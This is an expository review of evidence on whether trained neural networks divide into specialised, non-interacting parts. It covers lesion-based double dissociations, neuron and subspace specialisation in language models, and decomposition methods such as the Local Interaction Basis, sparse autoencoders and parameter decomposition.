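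In a real network, the random groupings should have the same group sizes as the proposed one, a similar spread over layers and similar single-ablation damages. Heads with large effects tend to have large interactions, so any group of important heads would stand out from a random group of unimportant ones. The researcher should also derive the proposed modules from other evidence, such as what the heads attend to, or from different prompts. Otherwise a grouping chosen for its pattern of interactions will pass a test based on the same interactions.

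The name circuit has some of the features one would look for in a test of modularity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads in the same functional group mostly have interactions of the same sign with the rest of the network. Name movers and most of their backups overlap with the rest, while the induction, duplicate token, previous token and S-inhibition heads depend on it. Erramilli divided each interaction between groups by the number of head pairs that span them and got 0.31 per pair between name movers and negative name movers, 0.05 between name movers and backups, and 0.03 between backups and negative name movers. Measuring the pairs inside each group and repeating the calculation for matched regroupings of the same heads would turn these figures into a test.

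## Whether networks separate into specialised parts

Most claims that a trained network is modular come from experiments that remove parts of it, which is simpler than measuring how the parts interact. A researcher removes one part, records which abilities suffer, and repeats this with another part. The aim is to find a double dissociation, in which each removal impairs a different function. Neuropsychologists have long taken this pattern as evidence that two functions use separate mechanisms. These experiments test for functional specialisation, which a network can have whether or not its parts interact.

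Earlier studies gave mixed answers. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry their state forward, on many laboratory tasks at once. Only some of the networks formed clusters of units that each served particular tasks. In 2020 Csordás and colleagues searched trained networks for the weights each function needs, and found that common architectures often learned the same operation twice instead of reusing it. In 2021 Filan and colleagues looked only at the weights and found that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than untrained ones into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues found that an image network trained on both faces and objects had split into two subnetworks. None of these studies settled whether a large language model keeps broad abilities in separate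 parts.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models divide their abilities as human brains do. Brain imaging suggests that people have partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. The researchers tested six open models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering these four areas: eight on language, 20 on arithmetic, logic and code, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

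Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". To find the neurons behind a task, Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

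The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23% of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6%. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps grouped the tasks much as the four domains do (an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the separation is only partial, since most of a task's top neurons do not appear in the top set of another task from its own domain. Even tasks from different domains overlap far more than two random sets of this size, which would overlap by only about 0.05%.

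Han and colleagues also ablated the neurons, because overlap doesn't show that they matter. While the model worked on one task, they set the top neurons for a different task to the values those neurons would have on the contrasting prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Own neurons ablated, own tasks | Own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, own tasks |
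|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Social reasoning shows the same pattern, but the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The average of 25.9 also depends on the mix of tasks. Because there are 20 formal tasks, they make up 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs, and many of these pairs are the same kind of arithmetic in different formats. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1, still far above 2.5.

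#### Controls and limits

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could produce overlap without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by clustering the tasks according to prompt similarity. The best similarity measure, which used a model that encodes the meaning of whole sentences, reached an agreement score of 0.39, half the score for neurons. When they controlled for this measure, belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap, but the effect was about a third as large as when they controlled for cruder measures. Shared wording probably explains part of the result. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples.

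As a second control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so the method does not produce four groups from every model given these prompts. But on the reasoning tasks, GPT-2 small answered both prompts of a pair correctly in only 3% to 9% of cases, where guessing would give 25%, because it tended to give the same answer to both. If it was not doing the reasoning, it had no reasoning neurons to find. The six larger models are also 200 to 1,000 times its size, so the comparison cannot show whether separation depends on ability, size or the instruction training that GPT-2 lacked.

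The size of the effect depends on two choices. One is how many neurons count as important:

| Neurons kept per task | Ratio of overlap, same domain to different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain (Qwen2.5-32B) | Accuracy lost, different domains (Qwen2.5-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Specialisation is strongest among the few neurons with the highest scores. A larger set includes neurons that many tasks use, and removing those neurons substantially harms performance in other domains.

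The size of the loss also depends on the replacement value. A value from the contrasting prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average value only removes information. Using averages instead reduced the accuracy loss in Qwen2.5-32B from 32.9 to 8.0 points on formal tasks and from 14.9 to 1.8 on physical tasks. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points, so the direction of the result holds. But the headline figure of 25.9 measures how far the chosen neurons can push the model towards wrong answers more than how much the model depends on them.

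Attribution patching can also miss neurons, because its estimate is close to zero for any neuron that others fully back up. If a group of such neurons served several domains, it would be missing from every domain's top 0.1%, and the domains would look more separate than they are. The analysis also covers only MLP neurons at one token position, which excludes the attention heads, where the interactions in the name circuit occur.

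Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation might arise because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. A brain saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but a transformer does the same amount of arithmetic whichever neurons are active, so saving energy can't be the reason there. The interference hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiments measure trained models and don't test it.

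### Specialised subspaces in networks without specialised neurons

A network can keep two functions apart even if every neuron serves both. Suppose one function reads the sum of two neurons' activations and another reads the difference. Ablating either neuron disrupts both functions, but if we ablate the direction that carries the sum, only the first function fails. Saha and colleagues built a test for such cases with three levels, each of which includes the one before:

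- At the level of neurons, each function has its own set of units.
- At the level of rotations, each function has its own set of directions, all at right angles to those of the other function.
- At the level of general linear maps, the directions need not be at right angles. A limit on how much the map may stretch some directions relative to others keeps it from becoming degenerate.

At each level, an optimiser searches for a transformation that divides the network's state into a subspace for function 1, a subspace for function 2 and a remainder. Saha and colleagues then zero one subspace at every time step, transform the state back and let the network continue. They score the result as

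$$\max\big(\min(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\big),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the loss of accuracy on task $i$ from ablating its own subspace and $c_i$ is the loss from ablating the other task's subspace. The score is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended one.

One set of networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The score is the smaller intended loss of accuracy minus the larger unintended one, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37.

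The other networks learned eleven tasks, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Saha and colleagues compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained one version with softplus units, whose output is never negative, and one with tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

| Network | Neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
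|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, eleven tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, eleven tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Ablating only neurons in the tanh networks would reveal no specialisation. Random responses would be right about a fifth of the time on the eleven-task test, so a perfect dissociation would score about 0.8. The softplus networks therefore come close to separating the two tasks completely. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the linear score for softplus should be at least as high as the rotation score of 0.73. It was only 0.70, so the optimiser missed the best solution.

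Saha and colleagues tested whether so flexible a search would find a dissociation in any network. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001 in the motion and colour networks, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. Tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, never scored above about 0.05 with any linear map. The method therefore finds separation only where the tasks differ, and tasks that share a computation seem to use the same machinery. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the remainder, which belongs to neither task, lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%.

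Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to pretrained vision and language models, looking for separate subspaces for the content and style of an image and for the grammar and meaning of a sentence. They tested these subspaces by retrieval, without ablating anything in the models, although they write in their abstract that these functions dissociate under ablation. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its content or its style. In one vision model, the style subspace retrieved images of the same style 16 times as often as the content subspace did. In GPT-2 XL, the grammar and meaning subspaces did not differ in selectivity at the level of neurons, but they were clearly selective after a general linear map.

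Retrieval shows that a model holds two kinds of information in separable form, but not that it uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Activity along that direction reflected the motion without driving the decision. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) likewise reports that a unit's recorded activity can be a poor guide to what it contributes. As a next step, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace of a vision model and checking whether the model stops recognising objects but still judges textures. So far, the evidence for causal specialisation in subspaces comes from recurrent networks of 256 units.

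### Does a double dissociation imply separate modules?

The practice of inferring modules from double dissociations comes from the study of patients with brain damage. One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The natural explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate places and that each patient had damage to a different place.

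Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced this pattern in a network that has no separate part for concrete or abstract words. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network learned to turn the spellings of 40 words into their meanings and the meanings into pronunciations. Each meaning was a pattern over 98 features, and concrete words had more active features than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and moved a rough pattern towards the nearest correct one.

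When Plaut cut connections between the spelling units and the next layer, the network lost mostly abstract words, whereas cutting connections to the clean-up units made it lose mostly concrete words. Concrete words have richer patterns, so the clean-up units can do more to repair them, while abstract words depend more on the connections from the spelling units. Both kinds of word use both sets of connections, in different proportions.

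Bullinaria disputes what this shows. The two damaged places contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so in Bullinaria's view the disagreement is only about whether to call them modules. The more substantial objection concerns the size of Plaut's network, which had ten units in each hidden layer. In work with the cognitive scientist Nick Chater, Bullinaria found that small networks with no specialised parts often show double dissociations, because a few units each contribute a large share of the output and act as accidental modules. In larger networks, where each unit contributes little, damage always hurt the same kind of item first, and only single dissociations remained. A network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires before the accidental double dissociations disappear.

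Some counterexamples remain even in large networks. Damage impairs networks less on frequent words and on words that follow a regular pattern. Bullinaria trained a network on frequent irregular items and rare regular items, and found that the same overall damage could produce a strong double dissociation between them, even though no part of the network specialised in either. The advantages of frequency and regularity decline at different rates, so which kind of item survives better depends on the damage.

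Two patients can show opposite patterns of performance on two tasks even when both tasks draw on a single resource. Suppose accuracy on task 1 equals the fraction of the resource that remains, while performance on task 2 is perfect above 60% and fails completely below it. A patient with 70% of the resource scores 70% on task 1 and 100% on task 2, while a patient with 40% scores 40% and 0%. The first patient does better on task 2 and the second does better on task 1, but the first outscores the second on both tasks. To rule out a shared resource of this kind, a researcher has to show that each patient outscores the other on one task.

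The results from Han and colleagues pass this check for three of the four domains. Scores on language tasks, for instance, fall by 20.4 points when the model loses language neurons and by 0.4 points when it loses others, while formal tasks show the reverse. That pattern could not arise just because one group of neurons is more important overall.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network, with only spelling units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each and cut 10% to 80% of one set of connections at random. When they cut connections between spelling and meaning, some of the 100 damaged copies at each level of damage did worse on abstract words and others on concrete words, even though the damage was to the same set of connections.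 Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always harmed performance on concrete words.

The double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections depends on selecting cases. On average, the damage harmed abstract words more, but some individual networks showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who sees only two patients cannot tell this kind of variation from a real difference between lesions, a concern Plaut also raised about single-case studies. Averages over many networks or prompts are much safer evidence, and Han and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both report them.

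Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for inferring modules, but that data on damage still constrain theories, since a whole class of models may fail to reproduce even a single dissociation. Plaut's network suggests that a double dissociation between two parts is good evidence that they do different things, but weaker evidence that their jobs match the categories the experimenter chose. Its clean-up units were not a module for concrete words, although a test with only concrete and abstract words would have made them look like one.

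The same caution applies to the "formal reasoning" neurons in language models. Han and colleagues selected these neurons at the point just before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, so some of the neurons might just help to write numbers. The overlap between arithmetic and code tasks is partly consistent with this explanation, since many of the code tasks also end in numbers. Testing the neurons on tasks that need arithmetic but end in a word, and on tasks that end in a number but need no arithmetic, would help to separate the two explanations.

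### Removing one part at a time

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) point out a further weakness of double dissociations, which is that the two lesions are never made at the same time. They illustrate what this can miss with a small network that an evolutionary algorithm built to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical human.

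They first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. The most damaging single cut was a connection from one neuron, number 0, back to itself. But removing neuron 0 along with all eleven of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm. Without the loop, the neuron presumably kept sending signals that disrupted the rest of the network, and removing the neuron stopped them. How important neuron 0 appears therefore depends on whether researchers test neurons or connections.

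Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed elements in combination. They estimated each element's Shapley value from 1,000 random orders of removal, using a method that *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced. By this measure, neuron 0 mattered most. They conclude that single lesions give biased results, which is fair if a researcher takes a small loss as proof that an element plays no role. But the single lesion, unlike the Shapley value, correctly predicts what happens when the intact network loses neuron 0.

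They also found a few pairs of elements in which a second lesion partly undid the damage of the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect in animal brains. It also occurs in GPT-2 small, where ablating the heads outside the name circuit restores about 1.08 of the logit difference that the model loses when the circuit is ablated. Studies that remove only one part at a time cannot detect these negative interactions.

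Lesioning every component one at a time can also suggest specialisation where none exists. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who simulated an old microprocessor, disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for one particular game, which would suggest that they are specialised for it. Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor performs a simple operation that is not specific to any game.

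Two parts can show a perfect double dissociation and still interact strongly. In this invented example, each function scores 10 when the network is intact.

| Removed | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Removing A harms only function 1, and removing B harms only function 2. But the pairwise interaction on function 1 is 10 − 4 − 0 = +6, and it is the same on function 2. Each part specialises in one function and backs up the other part. A double dissociation uses only the first three rows, which would be the same if the parts did not interact and the last row read 6 and 6.

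Han and colleagues replaced thousands of neurons at a time, but always the set for one task, so their results correspond to the first three rows. They could fill in the fourth by pooling the neurons of each domain and ablating the four domains in pairs, six in all. If ablating the physical and language neurons together reduced performance on physical tasks by about the sum of the separate reductions, that would be evidence that the two groups work independently as well as serving different functions. Accuracy is a coarse measure because a model can lose much of its margin for the right answer before its answer changes. The logit difference would detect weaker interactions.

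## How the choice of parts changes the interactions

All the interactions in the preceding sections are between parts that a researcher chose, usually attention heads, because the architecture already defines them. Dividing the same network into different parts can change the interactions, and sometimes leaves none.

### Removing an interaction by rotation

Take a network whose output is the product $xy$ of two internal quantities, with $x = 4$ and $y = 2$. Setting either one to zero lowers the output from 8 to 0, and setting both to zero does no further damage, so the interaction is 8 − 8 − 8 = −8. The same internal state can also be described by the sum $u = x + y$ and the difference $v = x - y$, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them. In these terms the output is

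$$xy = \tfrac14 u^2 - \tfrac14 v^2 ,$$

a function of $u$ plus a function of $v$.

| Parts | Intact | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 8 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating $v$ sets both $x$ and $y$ to 3, while ablating $u$ sets $x$ to 1 and $y$ to −1. The two rows differ only in what the experimenter chose to remove from the same network.

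A rotation like this exists for every quadratic function. The Hessian of a quadratic is the same symmetric table of numbers at every point, and for any such table there are perpendicular directions in which all the off-diagonal entries are zero.

No linear change of basis helps with $x^2y$. Suppose two directions $p = (p_1, p_2)$ and $q = (q_1, q_2)$ never interacted. The mixed second derivative along them would then have to be zero everywhere:

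$$2y\,p_1q_1 + 2x\,(p_1q_2 + p_2q_1) = 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

This requires $p_1q_1 = 0$ and $p_1q_2 + p_2q_1 = 0$. If $p_1 = 0$, then $p_2 \neq 0$, so $q_1 = 0$. Both directions then point along the $y$ axis, so they can't describe the whole state. The same happens if $q_1 = 0$.

Using more parts than dimensions does help, because

$$x^2y = \tfrac16\big[(x+y)^3 - (x-y)^3 - 2y^3\big].$$

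Three neurons that each cube their input could compute this function, and the effects of ablating the neurons' outputs would add exactly. The interaction between $x$ and $y$ would still occur, but inside the neurons.

Merging parts also removes interactions. Two heads that back each other up through the function $\min(1, a + b)$ have an interaction of +1, but the output depends only on $a + b$, so a researcher who treats the sum as one component finds no interaction. If all the parts are merged, the whole network becomes a single part that interacts with nothing and explains nothing. A better choice of parts therefore has to keep them simple as well as reduce their interactions.

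### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for a better set of directions in each layer of a trained network. They worked backwards from the output and transformed each layer in two steps. First they found the principal components of the layer's activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They dropped the components with almost no variation and rescaled the rest to equal variance. Then, on every input, they computed the slope of each feature in the next layer with respect to each direction in this one. They combined these slopes into one table, rotated the layer to line up with the table's singular vectors, which capture the main patterns in the slopes, and dropped directions that had no influence on the next layer.

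"Interaction" here means the strength of the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. This is closer to the heat flows in Herbert Simon's building than to the sense in which parts interact when their effects don't add. A linear layer can connect every input to every output, and the effects of its inputs still add exactly. The goal was a graph with few connections, which an algorithm could then divide into modules.

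In a small image classifier, the new features had sparser connections than principal components did. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the method isolated the features that mattered for the computation. In two language models, GPT-2 small and a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the connections were sometimes sparser than with principal components but still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't apply to large language models.

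Two assumptions may explain the failure. First, the method allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, but many researchers think language models store more, which is called superposition. Second, it uses the same rotation for every input. The slopes between two layers change with the input, so the sparsest rotation for one input may not suit another, just as no single pair of directions suits $x^2y$ at every point.

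### Whether sparse-autoencoder features compose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the first of these assumptions. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of the few that are active. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the features' effects on the model's output do not necessarily add.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of sparse autoencoder features fail to add. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the model's behaviour. Each feature had an even chance of being kept, and the rest of the activation was left unchanged. Their main measure is the share of interaction for this distribution of ablations, which they estimated by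 fitting an additive model to 256 subsets and testing it on 128 others.

The researchers used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and six behaviours, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement. To test how the choice of parts mattered, they compared the features with random rotations of the same 16 directions that kept the same total. The features had a lower share of interaction than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median share was 2% for the features and 12% for the rotations.

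If the response is roughly quadratic, a 16 by 16 table describes its curvature. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries, so it can only move curvature between the diagonal and the rest of the table. Curvature on the diagonal belongs to a single part and causes no interaction, because an experiment that only keeps or removes a part does not measure its response at intermediate strengths. Under the curvature formula, a lower share for the SAE features would therefore suggest that more of the model's curvature lies along single features.

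The control is fair in that rotating the parts doesn't change the average strength of each original feature or its spread across the experiment, so the rotated ablations are no larger overall. But a rotated ablation gives each feature an arbitrary strength, whereas an SAE ablation either keeps it at full strength or removes it. By a normal approximation, about a third of these arbitrary strengths are negative or above the original, which may push the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Comparing SAE features with neurons, or with a rotation chosen to reduce interactions, would be a harder test than comparing them with random rotations.

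Interactions remained among the features too. Ma and colleagues added a term for every pair of features and compared how well the fits with and without these terms ranked held-out combinations. They also steered Llama by adding 16 published feature directions to its activations in 1,024 combinations, and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions.

| Experiment | Additive fit | With pairwise terms |
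|---|---|---|
| Removing active features: rank correlation, average of 18 settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering: rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Steering: variation left unexplained | 64% | 39% |

An additive account is nearly enough for the features that are already active, but it misses most of the variation from steering. Steering adds directions that the prompt did not activate, which may move the activation further from its normal range. In most settings, the share of interaction also fell when only half of each feature's contribution was removed, as the curvature formula predicts.

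The share also fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, and in eight of nine for the random rotations, probably because less computation follows a late layer. Butler and colleagues found the opposite trend for attention heads in Llama, using a different kind of ablation. Neither experiment measures the amount of interaction at a given depth independently of the choice of parts and ablation. The SAE result also covers only 16 features at a time, so it doesn't measure how those features interact with the rest of the activation.

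### An interaction that later layers read as one quantity

Changing the variables can turn an interaction into a single effect. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave language models sentences stating that the time between January 13 and March 13 is the same as the time between May 13 and another date. The model has to supply the month, July. If the three given months are $A$, $B$ and $C$, the answer is $C + (B - A)$, with January following December.

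The researchers ran the model on all 1,728 combinations of three months and recorded the activation at the last token after each layer. They then used a functional ANOVA to split each activation into an average, one term for each month, one for each pair of months and one for all three. The pair and three-month terms are interactions among input words, not among heads. Each of these terms is a vector that the researchers can subtract from the activation.

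The intact Llama-3.1-8B had the right month among its top three guesses 85% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Subtracting the A–B term sharply lowered this accuracy around layers 15 to 17, as did subtracting the three-way term after layer 17. Subtracting the B–C or C–A term made little difference at any layer. When the researchers kept only the average and the three-way term in the later layers, the model did better than with its full activation.

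The A–B term depends mostly on the difference $B - A$, so this interaction becomes a single effect when the prompts are described by that difference instead of by separate months. In the later layers, the three-way term depends mostly on the answer, so it too becomes a single effect when the answer is used as a variable. Arora, Liu and colleagues checked that the model uses these quantities. Replacing the A–B vector for one difference with the vector for another moved the prediction by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from prompts about hours of the day also worked in prompts about months.

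Giving each word a separate additive effect on the activation would leave out the quantity the model depends on. But a large or well-organised interaction term isn't always important. The B–C and C–A terms also closely followed the corresponding differences, and the controls suggest that such patterns can arise whenever two of these words occur together. Only the ablations showed which terms the model used.

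### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It trains a set of components, each a full list of values for the network's weights, to have three properties:

- They add up to the original weights.
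- Only a few of them are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, in the sense that its weight matrices have low rank and so act on few directions.

The third requirement rules out a single component that contains the whole network. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then trains the few most important ones to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

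*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and trains a second network to estimate each one's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 0 can take any strength from absent to full, while one with importance 1 must stay at full strength. Training aims to keep the language model's output about the same for every permitted combination of strengths. There are far too many combinations to test, so training uses some random ones and some that an optimiser chooses to disrupt the output as much as possible.

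Ablating subcomponents in different combinations catches interactions that a single joint ablation misses. Suppose subcomponents A and B cancel each other, so that removing either causes damage of 1 but removing both causes none, an interaction of −2. An experimenter who only removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would wrongly conclude that A and B are unimportant. VPD also removes each without the other, so it counts both as important.

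Backups, however, can be hidden. If either A or B is enough, VPD can't treat both as unimportant, because removing both does harm. It can give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, and training favours this solution because it has fewer important pieces. B then looks idle, although it would take over if A were gone.

If every permitted ablation does almost no damage, the pieces marked unimportant have almost no low-order interactions with one another. The test never removes the important pieces, so it doesn't measure their interactions with one another or with the unimportant pieces.

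The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Random partial ablation of the rest raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training computation. The adversarial test was much harder. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions agree.

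| Optimisation steps for the attack | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition withstands short attacks fairly well but breaks down under long ones. The breakdown could come from many small additive effects rather than from interactions among the unimportant pieces. Suppose 10,000 pieces had perfectly additive effects of 0.001 each on some logit difference, half of them positive and half negative. Giving the pieces random strengths would change the total by about 0.03, but an attacker who removed only the positive ones would change it by 5. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to compare the damage from each attack with the sum of the damages from its parts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey add that complete robustness to attack would not necessarily be desirable.

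#### Attention as a sum over pairs

VPD also splits the matrices that produce queries and keys, and this makes one kind of interaction explicit. An attention score, before the softmax, becomes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} w_{cc'}\, a_c\, b_{c'} ,$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of query subcomponent $c$ at the current token, $b_{c'}$ is the activation of key subcomponent $c'$ at an earlier one, and $w_{cc'}$ depends on the weights and the distance between the tokens. Ablating $c$ removes all its terms and ablating $c'$ removes all of its own, so their shared term gets counted twice in the sum of the separate damages. Their pairwise interaction in the score is therefore exactly $-w_{cc'}a_cb_{c'}$, and there are no interactions of higher order.

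In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mostly when an earlier token activates a key subcomponent for "it" or for "there", as in "there is". Neither subcomponent raises the attention score without the other, as in an AND gate. Other pairs look additive on ordinary text because one member is nearly always active. One query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, so whether it attends to a punctuation mark depends almost entirely on the key subcomponents. The interaction is still multiplicative, and ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduces attention to recent tokens.

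This last behaviour appears in most heads of the layer, so a researcher who used heads as the parts would find several of them doing similar work. With subcomponents as the parts, the behaviour comes mainly from one query–key pair. Choosing subcomponents can therefore reduce the overlap among heads to a single pair, but the query and the key in that pair still interact.

### Descriptions that hold attention fixed

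Some additive descriptions remove interactions by freezing the steps that cause them. Elhage and colleagues froze attention weights, and Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 apply the idea to learned features. The method holds attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values on the prompt, so one feature's influence on another becomes a fixed linear weight. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers traced how groups of features connect into circuits and showed that the model Claude picked the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it.

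The effect of freezing is easiest to see in a product. Let the output be $xy$, where $x$ is an attention weight and $y$ is the content it selects. For simple numbers, take $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, so the output is 8. Suppose an earlier component contributes 1 to $x$ and 1 to $y$. Removing it lowers the output to 3 × 1 = 3, a damage of 5. With $x$ frozen at 4, the output falls only to 4 × 1 = 4, a damage of 4. The frozen description is exact for the run in which the researcher records $x$, but it omits any effect the component has by changing $x$.

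That omission would be serious in the name circuit. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing that attention should remove most of their effect.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, hold each component's selections fixed but still trace the scores that determine them. They write every attention head and MLP as $\phi(S)\,U$, where the scores $S$ determine how strongly the component selects each of its stored or incoming values $U$. Holding the selections $\phi(S)$ at their observed values makes the scores and the values additive over the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream. Their algorithm starts from the predicted word and passes credit backwards through these components, splitting it equally among the query, key and value at each head.

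Dividing an interaction equally among the query, key and value is a convention, since an attention head needs all three together. The Shapley value also splits a three-way AND into equal thirds. Chen and colleagues report that the results are stable when they change such choices.

The graph's results match those of ablation in several tests. Its scores for how strongly one component feeds others predicted the damage from cutting those connections, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers for Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads appeared as a source of the name movers' queries in every test, with a median rank of 1. These tests support using the graph to map which components feed which, but they don't test whether the effects of removing several components are additive.

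Components that make no difference to the task can also receive credit. Heads and MLPs in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sentences with versions that had three unrelated names, the known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but the first-layer components hardly changed. This comparison separates task-specific contributions from a constant background. It won't reveal backup heads, because credit depends on what a head contributes in the intact run, and backup heads contribute little there.

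### What clean neurons would show

The single neuron is the oldest candidate for a part. Many researchers gave it up because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property they called polysemanticity. Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026) that bad tools and misread examples caused much of this impression. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, one famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours.

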